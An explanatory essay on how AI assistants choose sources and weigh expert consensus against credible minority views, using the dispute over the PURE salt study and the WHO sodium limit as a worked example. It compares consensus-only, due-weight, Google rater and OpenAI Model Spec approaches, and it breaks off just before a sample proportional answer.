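# How AI assistants should present minority expert views and little-known sources

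## How an assistant chooses sources and views, with one disputed question as an example

An AI assistant is a system that answers questions in its own words, sometimes after searching the web and sometimes from its training alone. A search engine returns about ten links and leaves the reader to open some of them. An assistant returns one written answer, so it makes most of the choices about which expert views to report and which websites to draw on before the reader sees anything. Search engine users could always scroll down for more results, although *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) cites older studies in which people rarely looked past the first ten and often not past the third.

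An assistant's choice of sources and views matters most where experts disagree or where the best page gets few visitors. An assistant that repeats the majority view from famous sites will sometimes leave out a good objection, and one that looks for dissent will sometimes pass on nonsense. One disputed question is whether healthy people should eat as little salt as official guidelines recommend. Most specialists think they should, but a group of well-placed researchers with very large published studies disagrees.

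### From the question to the answer

Developers train an assistant's language model on an enormous amount of text, and what the model can state without looking anything up depends on what that text contained and, roughly, how often. Thousands of health pages advise people to cut salt. The case against the official limit appears in some journal articles, and the model may have retained nothing from a small website.

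Some AI systems answer from memory without searching the web. In September 2025, Kirsten and colleagues put 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and to five AI systems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could search but did not have to, consulted fewer than one web page per query on average, while Perplexity's Sonar, which always searched, consulted 14. GPT-4o answered all 249 questions about capital cities correctly from memory, but not searching led to errors on news. When asked how the boxer Ricky Hatton had died, it said he was alive. Newer models have replaced these, but a model that answers without searching still can't include anything published after its training.

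When an assistant does search the web, the product is usually called AI search. It writes an answer from what it finds, mostly with citations. The underlying technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents first and the model writes from them. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, describes the usual sequence of steps, and a view or a source can drop out at each one.

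1. The system rewrites the user's question into one or more search queries. A question about salt might become "recommended sodium intake adults", which will bring up guidelines and probably no study that disputes them. Nobody has judged the dissenting studies at this point. The query just doesn't look for them.
2. A search index returns a pool of candidate pages. Pages that the index lacks, or that use different words from the query, are missing from the pool.
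3. A ranking step reorders the pool, by relevance and often by some measure of the source's reliability, and cuts off the bottom.
4. The model can only take in so much text, so the system selects passages from the surviving pages. A paper's headline result may get through while the paragraph on its weaknesses stays behind.
5. The model writes the answer, blending those passages with what it retains from training. It can omit a view that was sitting in front of it, or shrink it to "some studies differ".
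6. The system attaches citations, which need not cover every page that shaped the text.

Running more queries at the start may not be enough to recover lost views. Tannenbaum cites an evaluation by Medrano and colleagues (2026) in which multiple queries retrieved more of the relevant material, but reranking and limited space could then erase the gain. Tannenbaum also cites Strauss and colleagues (2025), who studied roughly 14,000 conversations with search-enabled models. They found that the pages a system cited differed from the pages it apparently visited, by an amount that varied with the model, so a small site can supply a fact without getting a link.

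Tannenbaum compresses the chain into a product. For a given page, question, system and date,

$$P(\text{cited}) = P(\text{exposed}) \times P(\text{cited} \mid \text{exposed}),$$

where "exposed" means that the page reached the stage at which the model writes and cites. Take a page that the model would cite nine times in ten if it saw it, but that gets through the earlier steps only one time in twenty. Its overall chance is 4.5%. The finished answer doesn't reveal which factor was small, and that is awkward for anyone who wants to fix it. If the salt dissenters are missing, the model may have read them and left them out, or the query may never have gone near them, and the two faults need different repairs.

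Chance also affects which sources and views an assistant presents. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries two months later, only 18% of the web pages behind Google's AI Overviews (the written answers above its search results) appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for ordinary search. On questions with yes, no or neither as possible answers, up to 27% of answers changed within five minutes. One reader may therefore see a minority view that another reader asking the same question does not.

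### How many experts agree, and how famous the page is

An expert consensus is a view held by a large majority of the qualified specialists on a question. A minority expert position is one that some qualified specialists support with published evidence but most of their peers reject. A fringe claim has almost no support among specialists and no evidence that meets the field's standards. These three terms describe a claim's standing among specialists, whereas "long-tail source" describes a page's audience. A long-tail source is one of the very many sites or documents that each get few visits, links or citations.

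A source can easily be reliable without being well known, or well known without being reliable, though talk of "reputable sources" tends to treat the two as the same. The agricultural extension office of Sandoval County, New Mexico, hosts a copy of the *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*, the federal government's official nutrition advice, on a site that few people outside the county have reason to visit. Conversely, *The Lancet*, one of the world's most famous medical journals, published a 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues on twelve children that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Later research found no such link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010.

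In the debate over salt, the leading minority study appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while one collection of the majority's rebuttals, the University of Warwick's *Flawed methodology*, is a page on a university website. Ranking sources by fame alone would keep the study and drop that collection, while admitting only consensus views would do the opposite. Deciding how to treat obscure sources therefore doesn't settle how to treat unpopular views. Whether AI answers in fact rely on a few big sites is a separate question.

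### Four states of expert opinion

What an assistant should say also depends on how expert opinion is distributed. Experts may be divided, with no view held by a large majority, as physicists are over the interpretation of quantum mechanics. A strong majority may face a credible minority. The matter may be settled, with only fringe opposition, as with vaccines and autism. Or hardly anyone may have studied the question, for example whether a newly marketed plant extract improves sleep. In that case there is no consensus to report, though the seller's pages may give the impression of one.

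An assistant that treats a settled matter as divided creates false balance, presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence or the experts strongly favour one. Treating a live minority position as fringe hides real uncertainty. An assistant can't simply ask the experts how divided they are, because the parties to a dispute often disagree about that too. In the salt case, the critics speak of a "false controversy" and the dissenters of a "considerable controversy".

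### How much salt is healthy

The World Health Organization (WHO) advises adults to consume less than 2,000 mg of sodium a day, the amount in 5 g of salt, or just under a teaspoon. WHO's *Sodium reduction* (2025) puts the average adult's intake at 4,310 mg and associates 1.89 million deaths a year with excess sodium. WHO reasons that more sodium raises blood pressure, and that higher blood pressure leads to more heart attacks and strokes.

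The main challenge comes from the Prospective Urban Rural Epidemiology (PURE) study. *Urinary sodium and potassium excretion, mortality, and cardiovascular events* (2014) reports results for 101,945 people in 17 countries. Researchers estimated each person's daily sodium from one morning urine sample and followed the group for 3.7 years on average, during which 3,317 people died or had a major cardiovascular event. Risk followed a J-shaped curve and was lowest between 3 and 6 g of sodium a day. Compared with people at 4 to 6 g, those at 7 g or more had 15% higher odds of an event, and those below 3 g had 27% higher odds.

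To meet the WHO limit, the average adult would have to cut sodium by more than half. According to the PURE study, however, the average adult's intake is already in the safest range, and the WHO limit falls in a riskier one.

In *Sodium Intake and Health* (2021), Mente, O'Donnell and Yusuf, three of the researchers behind this position, argue that a J-shape is to be expected for an essential nutrient, since the body needs some sodium and too little should be harmful. They add that almost nobody eats as little sodium as recommended. In one long trial, counsellors urged people to get below 1.8 g a day, but after three years the participants averaged 3.2 g. As of 2021, nobody had run a randomised trial comparing low with moderate intake and measuring heart disease or death as the outcome. The three researchers still propose an average below 5 g a day for whole populations, so the dispute is about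 intakes from roughly 2 to 5 g.

Most of the criticism concerns the urine samples. The sodium in a person's urine varies a lot from day to day, and *The dietary management of sodium in children with kidney diseases*, a set of clinical recommendations, gives at least three separate 24-hour collections as the standard for judging one healthy adult's intake. PURE used a single sample per person and converted it to a daily estimate with the Kawasaki equation, which also uses creatinine (a waste product in urine), age, sex, height and weight.

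Campbell and Cappuccio (2026) object in *Research on dietary sodium with invalid methods does not advance scientific understanding* that the equation's inputs other than sodium predict illness on their own. Even if everyone is given the same sodium value, the equation can still produce an apparent association between "sodium" and disease. The estimates are also unstable. In a reanalysis of PURE's Chinese validation data, 68% of the people the method had placed in the lowest quarter of intake landed in a higher quarter the second time. More than 70 scientific organisations have called the method invalid.

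Mente and colleagues reply that many people fail to complete a 24-hour collection (30% could not manage even one in an American government study). They also point out that PURE's morning samples gave a rise in blood pressure of 2.11 mmHg per gram of sodium, close to the 2.42 that trials of sodium reduction found. But the formula includes age and weight, which are both associated with higher blood pressure, so they could explain part of the match.

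A second worry is reverse causation, in which illness leads people to eat less salt and the low intake then looks like the cause. *Sodium*, the systematic review for the Nordic Nutrition Recommendations, notes that PURE's low-sodium group was older and more often had heart disease or took medication for it. The review considers this, together with the poor measurement, a plausible explanation of the curve.

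The most telling test used both methods on the same people. Lab Manager's *Accurate Measurements of Sodium Intake Confirm Relationship with Mortality* describes a study of nearly 3,000 adults with slightly raised blood pressure who had given repeated 24-hour urine samples. Based on those samples, deaths rose in a straight line with sodium, but the Kawasaki formula produced a J-shaped curve. Biology seems unlikely to explain the difference.

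A larger analysis followed in November 2021, two months after the dissenters' review. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Reducing sodium and increasing potassium may lower risk of cardiovascular disease* (2021) describes how Yuan Ma and colleagues pooled six cohorts, with more than 10,000 adults in total and several 24-hour samples from each. Every extra 1,000 mg of sodium a day was associated with an 18% higher risk of cardiovascular disease, across a range of about 2,000 to 6,000 mg. This is the best evidence against the J-curve, though it is based on 571 events, compared with 3,317 in PURE, and its intake range barely extends below the WHO limit. Campbell, the critic of PURE, co-authored the study, so it and his letter are not wholly independent evidence.

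The 24-hour studies don't all agree, either. *24-h urinary sodium excretion and the risk of adverse outcomes* analyzed Finnish cohorts with one 24-hour urine collection per person and found the lowest disease risk at 7.0 to 8.8 g of salt a day (about 2.8 to 3.5 g of sodium). That is above the WHO limit and mostly inside the dissenters' range. The researchers declined to make a strong recommendation based on this result, partly because Finns ate so much salt when some of the cohorts began.

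Official advice has hardly moved. In May, WHO (2026) issued new salt-reduction policies that kept the 2,000 mg sodium limit. The American guidelines released in January kept their limit at 2,300 mg for everyone aged 14 and over, although the law firm Covington's *Release of the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2026) notes that they now put little emphasis on cutting down. *Pathophysiological Mechanisms and Clinical Controversies of Sodium-Induced Hypertension*, a review from June 2026, still calls the long-term effects debated, but finds that risk rises in a roughly straight line with sodium intake where researchers measured sodium well.

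On salt, then, most experts hold one view and a credible minority disagrees, and the better measurements mostly support the majority. The harm that PURE found at low intakes is probably largely an artefact. But the benefit to a healthy person of cutting sodium from 3 g to 2 g is less certain than a flat official limit suggests.

### Four positions

For a question in this state, there are four main positions on what an assistant should do:

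- It should state the expert consensus and leave dissent out unless the user asks for it.
- It should give each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources, a rule that Wikipedia's editors call due weight.
- It should weigh the evidence itself and report where that leads, even against the majority.
- It should show the full range of defensible views and let the reader judge between them.

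## The case for stating the expert consensus and leaving dissent out by default

Most people who ask an assistant about salt can't judge whether the Kawasaki equation distorted PURE's results, a question specialists have argued over for years. On this view, an assistant that lays out both sides asks readers to make a judgment they can't make. On health, money and safety, it should instead report what the field has established, and people who want the dissent can ask for it.

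Some arithmetic with invented numbers makes the argument sharper. Suppose that when a strong majority of experts faces a credible minority, the majority is right nine times in ten. An assistant that always reports the majority view is then wrong one time in ten. Now suppose that a second assistant presents both views, and 30% of readers side with the minority whatever its merits. The share of readers who end up with the wrong view is

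$$0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.34.$$

With these numbers, hearing the dissent helps only if readers side with the minority more than nine times as often when it is right as when it is wrong. That is hard for people who can't follow the technical argument.

The sum counts every reader as right or wrong, but a reader who learns of a dispute may instead become less sure, which is sometimes the correct response. Nobody knows the true odds for a given dispute, either. How readers react needs to be tested in experiments, but there is some reason for caution about repeating claims even when an assistant rebuts them. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites research in which fact-checks improved people's knowledge, but repeated exposure to the falsehoods still shifted their attitudes.

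### Google's rule for web pages

Google already applies a version of this rule to search results. It pays outside firms for the work of about 16,000 "raters", who score pages using a public manual whose current edition dates from September 2025. No single rating changes a page's ranking, but Google pools the ratings to test its ranking systems and help train them (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*).

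Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) sets its strictest standards for topics called "Your Money or Your Life", where bad information could damage someone's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. Raters ask whether a careful person would seek out experts to prevent harm, and whether even small errors could hurt someone. When to go to the emergency room clearly qualifies, how often to replace a toothbrush is borderline, and how often to wash jeans doesn't qualify. A daily salt limit for healthy adults probably falls between the emergency room and toothbrush questions.

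On these topics Google wants pages to be accurate and consistent with "well-established expert consensus". Personal stories, such as a patient's account of coping with cancer treatment, can score well if they are safe and don't contradict the experts. Raters must give the lowest score to health advice that contradicts the consensus and could cause serious harm or keep someone from life-saving treatment. They must also give it to other harmful claims that contradict what authorities in the field widely agree on, such as the claim that lemons cure cancer. Both rules apply even to official or expert-looking sources.

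Google also limits the rule to harmful claims, so contradicting the experts isn't enough for the lowest score. Raters should not mark down a page as harmfully misleading when its claims are reasonably debatable and no single answer is established. Google's example is the relative merits of different healthcare systems.

The PURE paper would be much harder to rate than the manual's examples, like the lemons. It contradicts official health advice, and people might eat more salt because of it, but it also reports a large study in a leading journal. A rater would have to decide whether the consensus on intakes between 2 and 5 g of sodium is "well-established", and Google asks raters to research such claims only as much as the time for the task allows.

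The rule harms little-known sites less than one might expect. Google tells raters not to count a small website's lack of reputation for or against it. The New Mexico county office that hosts a copy of the federal dietary guidelines would easily pass the consensus test. On health topics, however, raters judge a site's reputation by what experts have written about it, and experts seldom write about small sites.

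Google's rule becomes harsher when an assistant applies it. When Google lowers one page in a list of ten, the reader still has nine others and may find the objection in one of them. An assistant gives only one answer, so if it leaves the objection out, readers won't see it unless they ask.

### Manufactured doubt

Much of the support for the consensus position comes from the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway tell in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). When research tied smoking to lung cancer, cigarette companies funded studies that cast doubt on the link, because they only had to make the question look open, not prove that smoking was safe. A 1969 memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson contains the line "Doubt is our product." Oil companies and sympathetic think tanks later used the same approach on climate change, with some of the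 same people. The physicist Frederick Seitz ran a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds and helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which disputed the evidence for global warming.

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) describes a draft plan, leaked to the press in 1998, by people from oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups. They wanted to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views and train them in public relations. They proposed to spend $600,000 on media relations and to measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. A reporter who quoted "both sides" out of professional habit would have helped raise that percentage at no cost to them. An assistant that added "some scientists disagree" to every answer would help such a campaign in a similar way.

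Boykoff and Boykoff found 3,543 news stories from 1988 to 2002 that mentioned global warming in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal*, and read about every sixth one, 636 in all. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. In 53% of the 340, the reporter gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution. About 6% emphasised doubts about the human contribution, and about 6% left those doubts out.

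In 1988 and 1989 most stories stressed the human contribution, as scientists did. Balanced coverage became dominant in 1990. By then a small group of sceptics had become regular sources and the issue had become political, even though scientists were growing more confident.

This is good but limited evidence that false balance happened. The two researchers also counted 78% of stories about what to do as balanced, and treated that too as a departure from scientific consensus. Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that the newspapers misrepresented the science but objects that the study conflates what scientists had found with what governments ought to do about it. The objection seems logically right to me, because agreement on a cause doesn't settle a policy. It applies to salt too, where "sodium raises blood pressure" is a finding and "everyone should stay below 2,000 mg" is a recommendation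 that also depends on what is practical.

The study also supports a weaker policy than leaving dissent out, which is to include it with less emphasis. Boykoff and Boykoff judged that the stories closest to the science were the 35% that presented both sides but emphasised one, and they objected to giving both sides equal space. Newspapers also corrected the problem fairly quickly. Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?* reports a later study by Max Boykoff, which found that balanced coverage had fallen enough by 2005 and 2006 that the papers were roughly in line with the scientists.

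### When dissent harms inquiry

The dissent on tobacco and climate was bad, and somebody paid to spread it. Before using those cases to judge dissent about salt, we need a way to tell that kind of dissent from the ordinary kind, which most philosophers think is essential to science.

Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, argue that some dissent slows science down. It can force researchers to keep answering objections they have already answered, and it can make them afraid to study a topic or state a conclusion firmly. The paper's main example is Michael Mann, whose "hockey stick" graph showed temperatures rising steeply in the twentieth century. After two critics published papers that Biddle and Leuschner consider deeply flawed, a congressman wrote to Mann in 2005 demanding his funding sources, computer code and research history. Biddle and Leuschner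 have less evidence that dissent makes researchers afraid. They cite studies that found official climate reports had underestimated emissions and sea-level rise, but they offer this only as grounds for worry and call for more research.

They judge dissent by the risk of error rather than by its motives, since some climate sceptics are sincere and motives are hard to establish. Anyone who judges a hypothesis on incomplete evidence may wrongly accept it or wrongly reject it, and the two mistakes can hurt different people. If a regulator wrongly concludes that a chemical is harmful, its manufacturer loses money (a "producer risk"), but if the regulator wrongly concludes that it is safe, the public gets ill (a "public risk"). They consider dissent harmful if it meets four conditions together. For salt, the hypothesis under attack is that healthy adults lower their risk of heart disease by cutting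 sodium to the WHO limit.

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science. Salt seems to meet this condition, given the number of deaths that WHO associates with excess sodium. But some of those deaths are among people with very high intakes, whom the dissenters would also like to eat less salt, so the disputed part of the toll is smaller.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards. This one probably holds too, because PURE relied on a single urine sample per person. The dissenters' point that 24-hour collections are impractical is fair but doesn't make the estimates any better.
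3. The research guards against producer risks at the public's expense. Biddle and Leuschner illustrate this with bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that acts like oestrogen. Some industry-funded studies tested it on a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen, which made harm hard to find. PURE's method may also have tilted the result in the food industry's favour. Still, if low sodium really is dangerous, the official advice hurts the public, and PURE was guarding against that mistake as well. The condition is doubtful here.
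4. Producer risks and public risks fall largely on different people. For salt they only partly do. Food companies would pay to change their recipes if governments pushed intakes down, but if the hypothesis is false, the people who followed the advice might pay with their health.

So the salt dissent probably meets two of the four conditions and doesn't clearly meet the other two. It could still be harmful, because Biddle and Leuschner claim only that meeting all four is enough to make dissent harmful. They also grant that poor research can help by provoking discussion. PURE may have done this, since it gave other researchers a strong reason to check the curve with better measurements.

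*On epistemically detrimental dissent*, a critique of their account, argues that severe consequences and outside agendas are neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to be detrimental. It argues instead that dissent is detrimental when skewed science is effectively disseminated to the public. If this is correct, assistants have more reason to be cautious, because they disseminate information. A flawed study could do much more damage in millions of health answers than in a journal that few people read.

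In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that no workable criteria identify harmful dissent without also catching legitimate dissent. Bad faith is hard to prove, and a critic with bad motives may still have a good objection. Scientists disagree about which standards apply, and sometimes the dissent is about the standards themselves. Tests based on who bears which risk depend on value judgments about which reasonable people differ. The salt case supports their argument fairly well, since whether the third and fourth conditions are met depends on how one weighs a food company's costs against two possible harms to the public.

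They also warn that attacking dissent can damage the trust it is meant to protect. People who see scientists silencing or discrediting critics may conclude that the scientists have something to hide. They think it is better to address the reasons for distrust, such as commercial conflicts of interest.

Defenders of the consensus position can reasonably reply to the first argument that an assistant that leaves out all dissent by default doesn't need to sort the harmful kind from the legitimate kind. It only needs to know the consensus, which is usually easier. But this default excludes PURE along with the lemons. The warning about trust is harder to answer. Saying nothing about dissenters is milder than attacking them, but a reader who gets an unqualified answer about salt and then comes across PURE in the *New England Journal of Medicine* may wonder what else the assistant has left out.

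### The answer on salt

Asked how much salt a healthy adult should eat, an assistant that followed this position might write:

> The World Health Organization recommends that adults eat less than 5 g of salt a day (2,000 mg of sodium), which is just under a teaspoon. The American limit is a little higher, at 2,300 mg of sodium. The average adult eats about twice the WHO limit. Eating less salt lowers blood pressure, which reduces the risk of heart attacks and strokes. If you have a medical condition or take regular medication, your doctor can advise you on what limit suits you.

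This is a good answer for most people. Someone who eats 8 g of sodium a day loses nothing by not hearing about PURE, because the dissenters would also tell them to cut down.

People whose intake is already moderate lose out. Someone who gives up bread and restaurant meals to get from 3 g to 2 g is making a real sacrifice for a benefit that researchers haven't shown in a randomised trial, and the assistant doesn't tell them this. Offering to explain the dissent on request doesn't help much, since a reader who has never heard of the dispute has no reason to ask. The assistant could partly fix this without mentioning the dissenters, by adding that the evidence for cutting down is strongest for people who eat a lot of salt and weaker for those already near the limit.

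## The case for giving each view space in proportion to its support

An assistant could instead follow the due weight position, mentioning the salt dissenters briefly and spending most of its answer on the majority view. Someone who eats 3 g of sodium a day would then learn that a few researchers see no benefit in going lower, and someone who eats 8 g would still be told clearly to cut down.

The basic argument for due weight is accuracy. If 15% of specialists disagree with the rest, an answer that omits them misrepresents the field, and so does one that gives them half the space. The assistant doesn't have to decide who is right, and small errors in estimating support do little damage. If it puts a view's support at 10% when the true figure is 15%, a 300-word answer gives that view 15 words too few. If it instead leaves out every view below some cut-off, the same error can determine whether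 readers hear of the view at all.

### Wikipedia's rule

Wikipedia's volunteers have used a rule like this since the site's early years, because people who disagree have to write the same article. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes the English edition's policy, which tells editors to explain the major points of view, "giving due weight for their prominence". Prominence here means prominence in reliable published sources, not popularity among editors or the general public. The site has more than 200 language editions with their own policies, and in June a working group proposed a short common neutrality standard that all of them could use, according to The Signpost (2026), a newspaper for Wikipedia's editors.

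Editors can give a view too much weight without writing much about it, for example by putting it near the top or choosing a flattering picture. Wikipedia gives the example of a sentence saying that Simon Wiesenthal described the Holocaust as a program to exterminate the Jews, but David Irving disputes this. Each side gets one name, so a position that almost no historian holds looks like half of a debate. An assistant that wrote "WHO recommends under 2,000 mg of sodium, but the PURE researchers disagree" would make a much milder version of the same mistake.

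Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, gave editors a quick test in a mailing-list post in September 2003:

- If most people in the field hold a view, it should be easy to back it up from commonly accepted reference texts.
- If a significant minority holds it, it should be easy to name prominent adherents.
- If only a tiny minority holds it, it doesn't belong in Wikipedia, true or not, except perhaps in a separate article about that view.

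An assistant could run this test with a few searches. Official guidelines state the majority view on salt, and dissenters such as Mente, O'Donnell and Yusuf are easy to name, so their view qualifies as a significant minority view. The claim that lemons cure cancer fails the test.

The test's second point, about prominent adherents, can mislead more easily than it seems. Frederick Seitz, who helped found the institute that disputed global warming, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and few adherents are more prominent than that. The test also doesn't settle how much space a significant minority should get.

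### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, comes closer to due weight than any other AI company's published rules. On topics with several perspectives, the model should describe the significant views fairly, particularly those with support in reliable sources. It should make the best case for each and divide its attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI thus adds evidence to the measure Wikipedia's editors use, which is prominence in the sources.

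The rule does not apply when there is no valid opposing view. The model should then answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality". On whether the Earth is flat, for example, it should emphasize the position with the strongest scientific support. But the model has to judge whether an opposing view is valid, and for a dispute like the one over salt, that judgment determines whether the dissenters get any space.

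OpenAI also lists selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints among the ways an assistant could steer people toward an agenda. An assistant with a policy of leaving out credible dissent would have trouble complying with that guidance.

If a user asks, the model should generally agree to argue for any point on a spectrum of opinion, such as limiting city buildings to three stories. A user could therefore get the salt dissenters' full case by asking for it. Developers who build products on the model can also set a viewpoint. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has the assistant oppose affirmative action, and the user may not know this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone can shift with the context of a conversation, but objectivity changes only on an explicit instruction.

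It is hard to tell what "proportionately" would mean in practice. The company's sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy has 54 words in favor and 64 against, a reasonable split for a question about values. None of its examples for this rule involves a scientific dispute where most experts take one side.

This wording comes from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly about teenagers, mistaken premises in users' questions and the model's own limits, and mention no change to the rule on proportion. The company also says the document is partly a target that its models don't yet fully meet.

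Language models have had difficulty following neutrality rules in the past. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues asked models to spot edits that were biased by Wikipedia's standards, and the models were right only 64% of the time. The study first appeared in 2024, so current models may do much better. It also tested for bias in general, which includes more than giving views the wrong amount of space.

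### How to estimate support

To apply the rule, an assistant needs some idea of how many specialists hold each view. The most direct way to find out is to survey them. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly asks a panel of prominent economists whether they agree with a statement about policy and how confident they are, and publishes each person's answer. In 2012, about four in five of its American panel disagreed that rent control had improved the supply and quality of affordable housing, and 2% agreed.

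Few other fields have a comparable panel, and where one exists, the result depends on whom the organizers invite and how they word the statement. For example, a salt researcher could agree that most people eat too much salt and still reject the 2,000 mg limit.

Counting how many experts hold each view also hides how confident they are. Suppose all 100 specialists think a theory has a 20% chance of being right. None of them holds the theory, so a count would give it no space, but readers should hear about it. Surveys can avoid this problem by asking for probabilities. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute did so in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts. On average, they put the chance of a natural origin at 77% and of a research accident at 21%.

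A good systematic review shows where the evidence points and how certain it is, but not how many specialists accept it. The reviewers collect every study that meets criteria they set in advance, grade the quality of those studies and often pool the results. The choice of criteria can matter a great deal. In *Why do we think we know what we know?*, Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016) looked at ten systematic reviews of salt and health. When one review included a given study, the chance that another review also included it was only 27%, so reviewers who seemed to disagree about the evidence were largely reading different studies.

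The third method, counting papers, takes little effort, and an assistant could do it by itself. Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, classified nearly 12,000 abstracts. Of those that took a position on the cause of global warming, 97% endorsed human causation. But about two thirds of all the abstracts took no position, so only about a third of the total endorsed it. The 97% is the more sensible figure, since authors seldom restate what everyone in their field accepts, but an assistant that counted mechanically could easily report one third instead.

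Trinquart and his colleagues made a similar count for salt. Of 269 reports published between 1978 and 2014, 54% supported the idea that cutting salt benefits whole populations, 33% contradicted it and 13% were inconclusive. That makes the dissent look larger than the guidelines suggest. However, about two thirds of the reports were comments, letters or non-systematic reviews, so a few prolific writers can be counted many times. The tally also gives weak and strong studies equal weight and ends before the pooled 24-hour measurements that now favor the majority.

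One of these methods could easily put a view's support at 10% and another at 30%. For most questions, an assistant probably can't do much better than sort views into Wales's three categories and perhaps guess roughly whether a minority is large or small.

### What fits into fifteen words

Even exact numbers would leave a problem. Suppose that 80, 15 and 5 of 100 specialists hold three different views. A 300-word answer then gives them 240, 45 and 15 words. Here is what 15 words can do for the PURE researchers:

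> A few researchers think low salt intake is risky, citing a study of 100,000 people.

The reader learns that the view exists. There is no room for the J-shaped curve, for the argument that the body needs some sodium, or for the trouble with the urine samples. Yet OpenAI wants the strongest arguments for each position as well as proportional attention, and at this length a model can't provide both. If a fair statement of a view's best argument takes $m$ words and a share $s$ of specialists hold the view, a strictly proportional answer needs

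$$N = \frac{m}{s}$$

words in total. With 60 words for the argument, a view with 15% support needs an answer of 400 words, and one with 5% needs 1,200. Hardly anyone who asks about salt wants to read 1,200 words.

One solution is to set a minimum length. If every view that qualifies gets at least 40 words and the two larger groups share the rest in proportion, the split becomes 219, 41 and 40 words. The smallest view then gets almost as much space as one with three times its support. A minimum also lets the smallest group gain space by splitting, since three schools that each qualify would get 120 words in total.

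The assistant can correct some of this by stating the support outright ("about one specialist in twenty thinks..."). That seems sensible anyway, since few readers will work out the level of support from the length of a paragraph. But it may not be enough. In an experiment by the psychologist Derek Koehler, reading a comment from each side distorted people's sense of the support even when they also saw such numbers.

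The other solution is for the assistant to offer more detail. "A few specialists disagree, and I can explain why if you would like to know" is also 15 words. Under the consensus position, readers had no reason to ask about a dispute they had never heard of, but this sentence gives them a reason. Many won't ask, but those with the most at stake probably will.

The risk is that a user who accepts the offer gets a persuasive case for the dissenters and nothing on the other side. Wikipedia's editors have a good rule for this. An article about a minority view can describe it at length, but it must make clear which parts are the minority's view and explain the majority's well enough for readers to see how the two differ. An assistant could follow the same rule unless the user explicitly asks for only one side.

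### When acceptance and evidence disagree

The main objection to due weight is that how widely experts accept a view may not match how strong its evidence is. Nearly all dentists recommend flossing, but *Home use of interdental cleaning devices, in addition to toothbrushing* (Worthington et al., 2019), a review of the trials, found only low-certainty evidence that it reduces gum inflammation. A surprising new result can have good evidence and almost no adherents, because most specialists haven't read it yet. OpenAI ties the attention a view gets to both its acceptance and its evidence but gives no rule for combining them.

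Wikipedia's editors avoid the conflict by following published sources. Anyone who can prove a theory that almost nobody believes has to publish it elsewhere first and wait for reliable sources to discuss it, so Wikipedia is late by design. The policy is reasonable for anonymous volunteers who can't check each other's qualifications. A defender could add that experts' acceptance of a view is evidence for it, since specialists have usually read the studies and know the pitfalls. That argument is weaker when the experts have mostly copied one another.

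A better reply is to report expert acceptance and the strength of the evidence separately, which requires no formula. For example, an assistant could say, "Nearly all dentists recommend flossing, although the trials behind the advice are weak." But somebody has to judge that the trials are weak. If a recent systematic review exists, the assistant can use its conclusion. Otherwise, the assistant must either go by acceptance alone or weigh the evidence itself, which goes beyond measuring support.

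Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Wales, makes a different objection to the rule in *Revive the original neutrality policy*. He argues that Wikipedia's editors settle the outcome before they weigh any views, by deciding which views are "significant" and which sources are "reliable". People with different worldviews disagree about both. He adds that neutrality is always relative to some range of views. An encyclopedia of American politics, for example, can take for granted a right to own guns that one about British politics can't. He prefers articles that take no side on divisive topics, even where one side dominates in universities. Wikipedia has since banned him. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026) reports that he was banned for trying to recruit his followers to help change the rules on viewpoints, not for the proposal itself.

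Sanger's best example is the origin of COVID-19. According to him, Wikipedia's editors at first either kept out the theory that the virus had leaked from a laboratory or labeled it a conspiracy theory. In June 2025 an article still described such explanations as "not supported by evidence". The experts who gave a research accident a 21% chance on average evidently didn't think the idea was baseless. By their estimate, a 300-word answer should have given the theory about 60 words. Due weight would have let the theory in, so one could say that the editors misapplied a sound rule. Sanger could fairly answer that they misapplied it in choosing sources, which is the step he complains about.

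He goes too far in asking that popular views count regardless of what experts think. Public opinion about sodium is almost no evidence of what sodium does to arteries, so on questions like that, the people to count are those who study the subject. His objection has more force on religion and politics, where it is much less clear who the experts are. Even on salt, blood-pressure doctors might divide differently from epidemiologists.

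### A proportional answer on salt

An assistant that followed this position might write:

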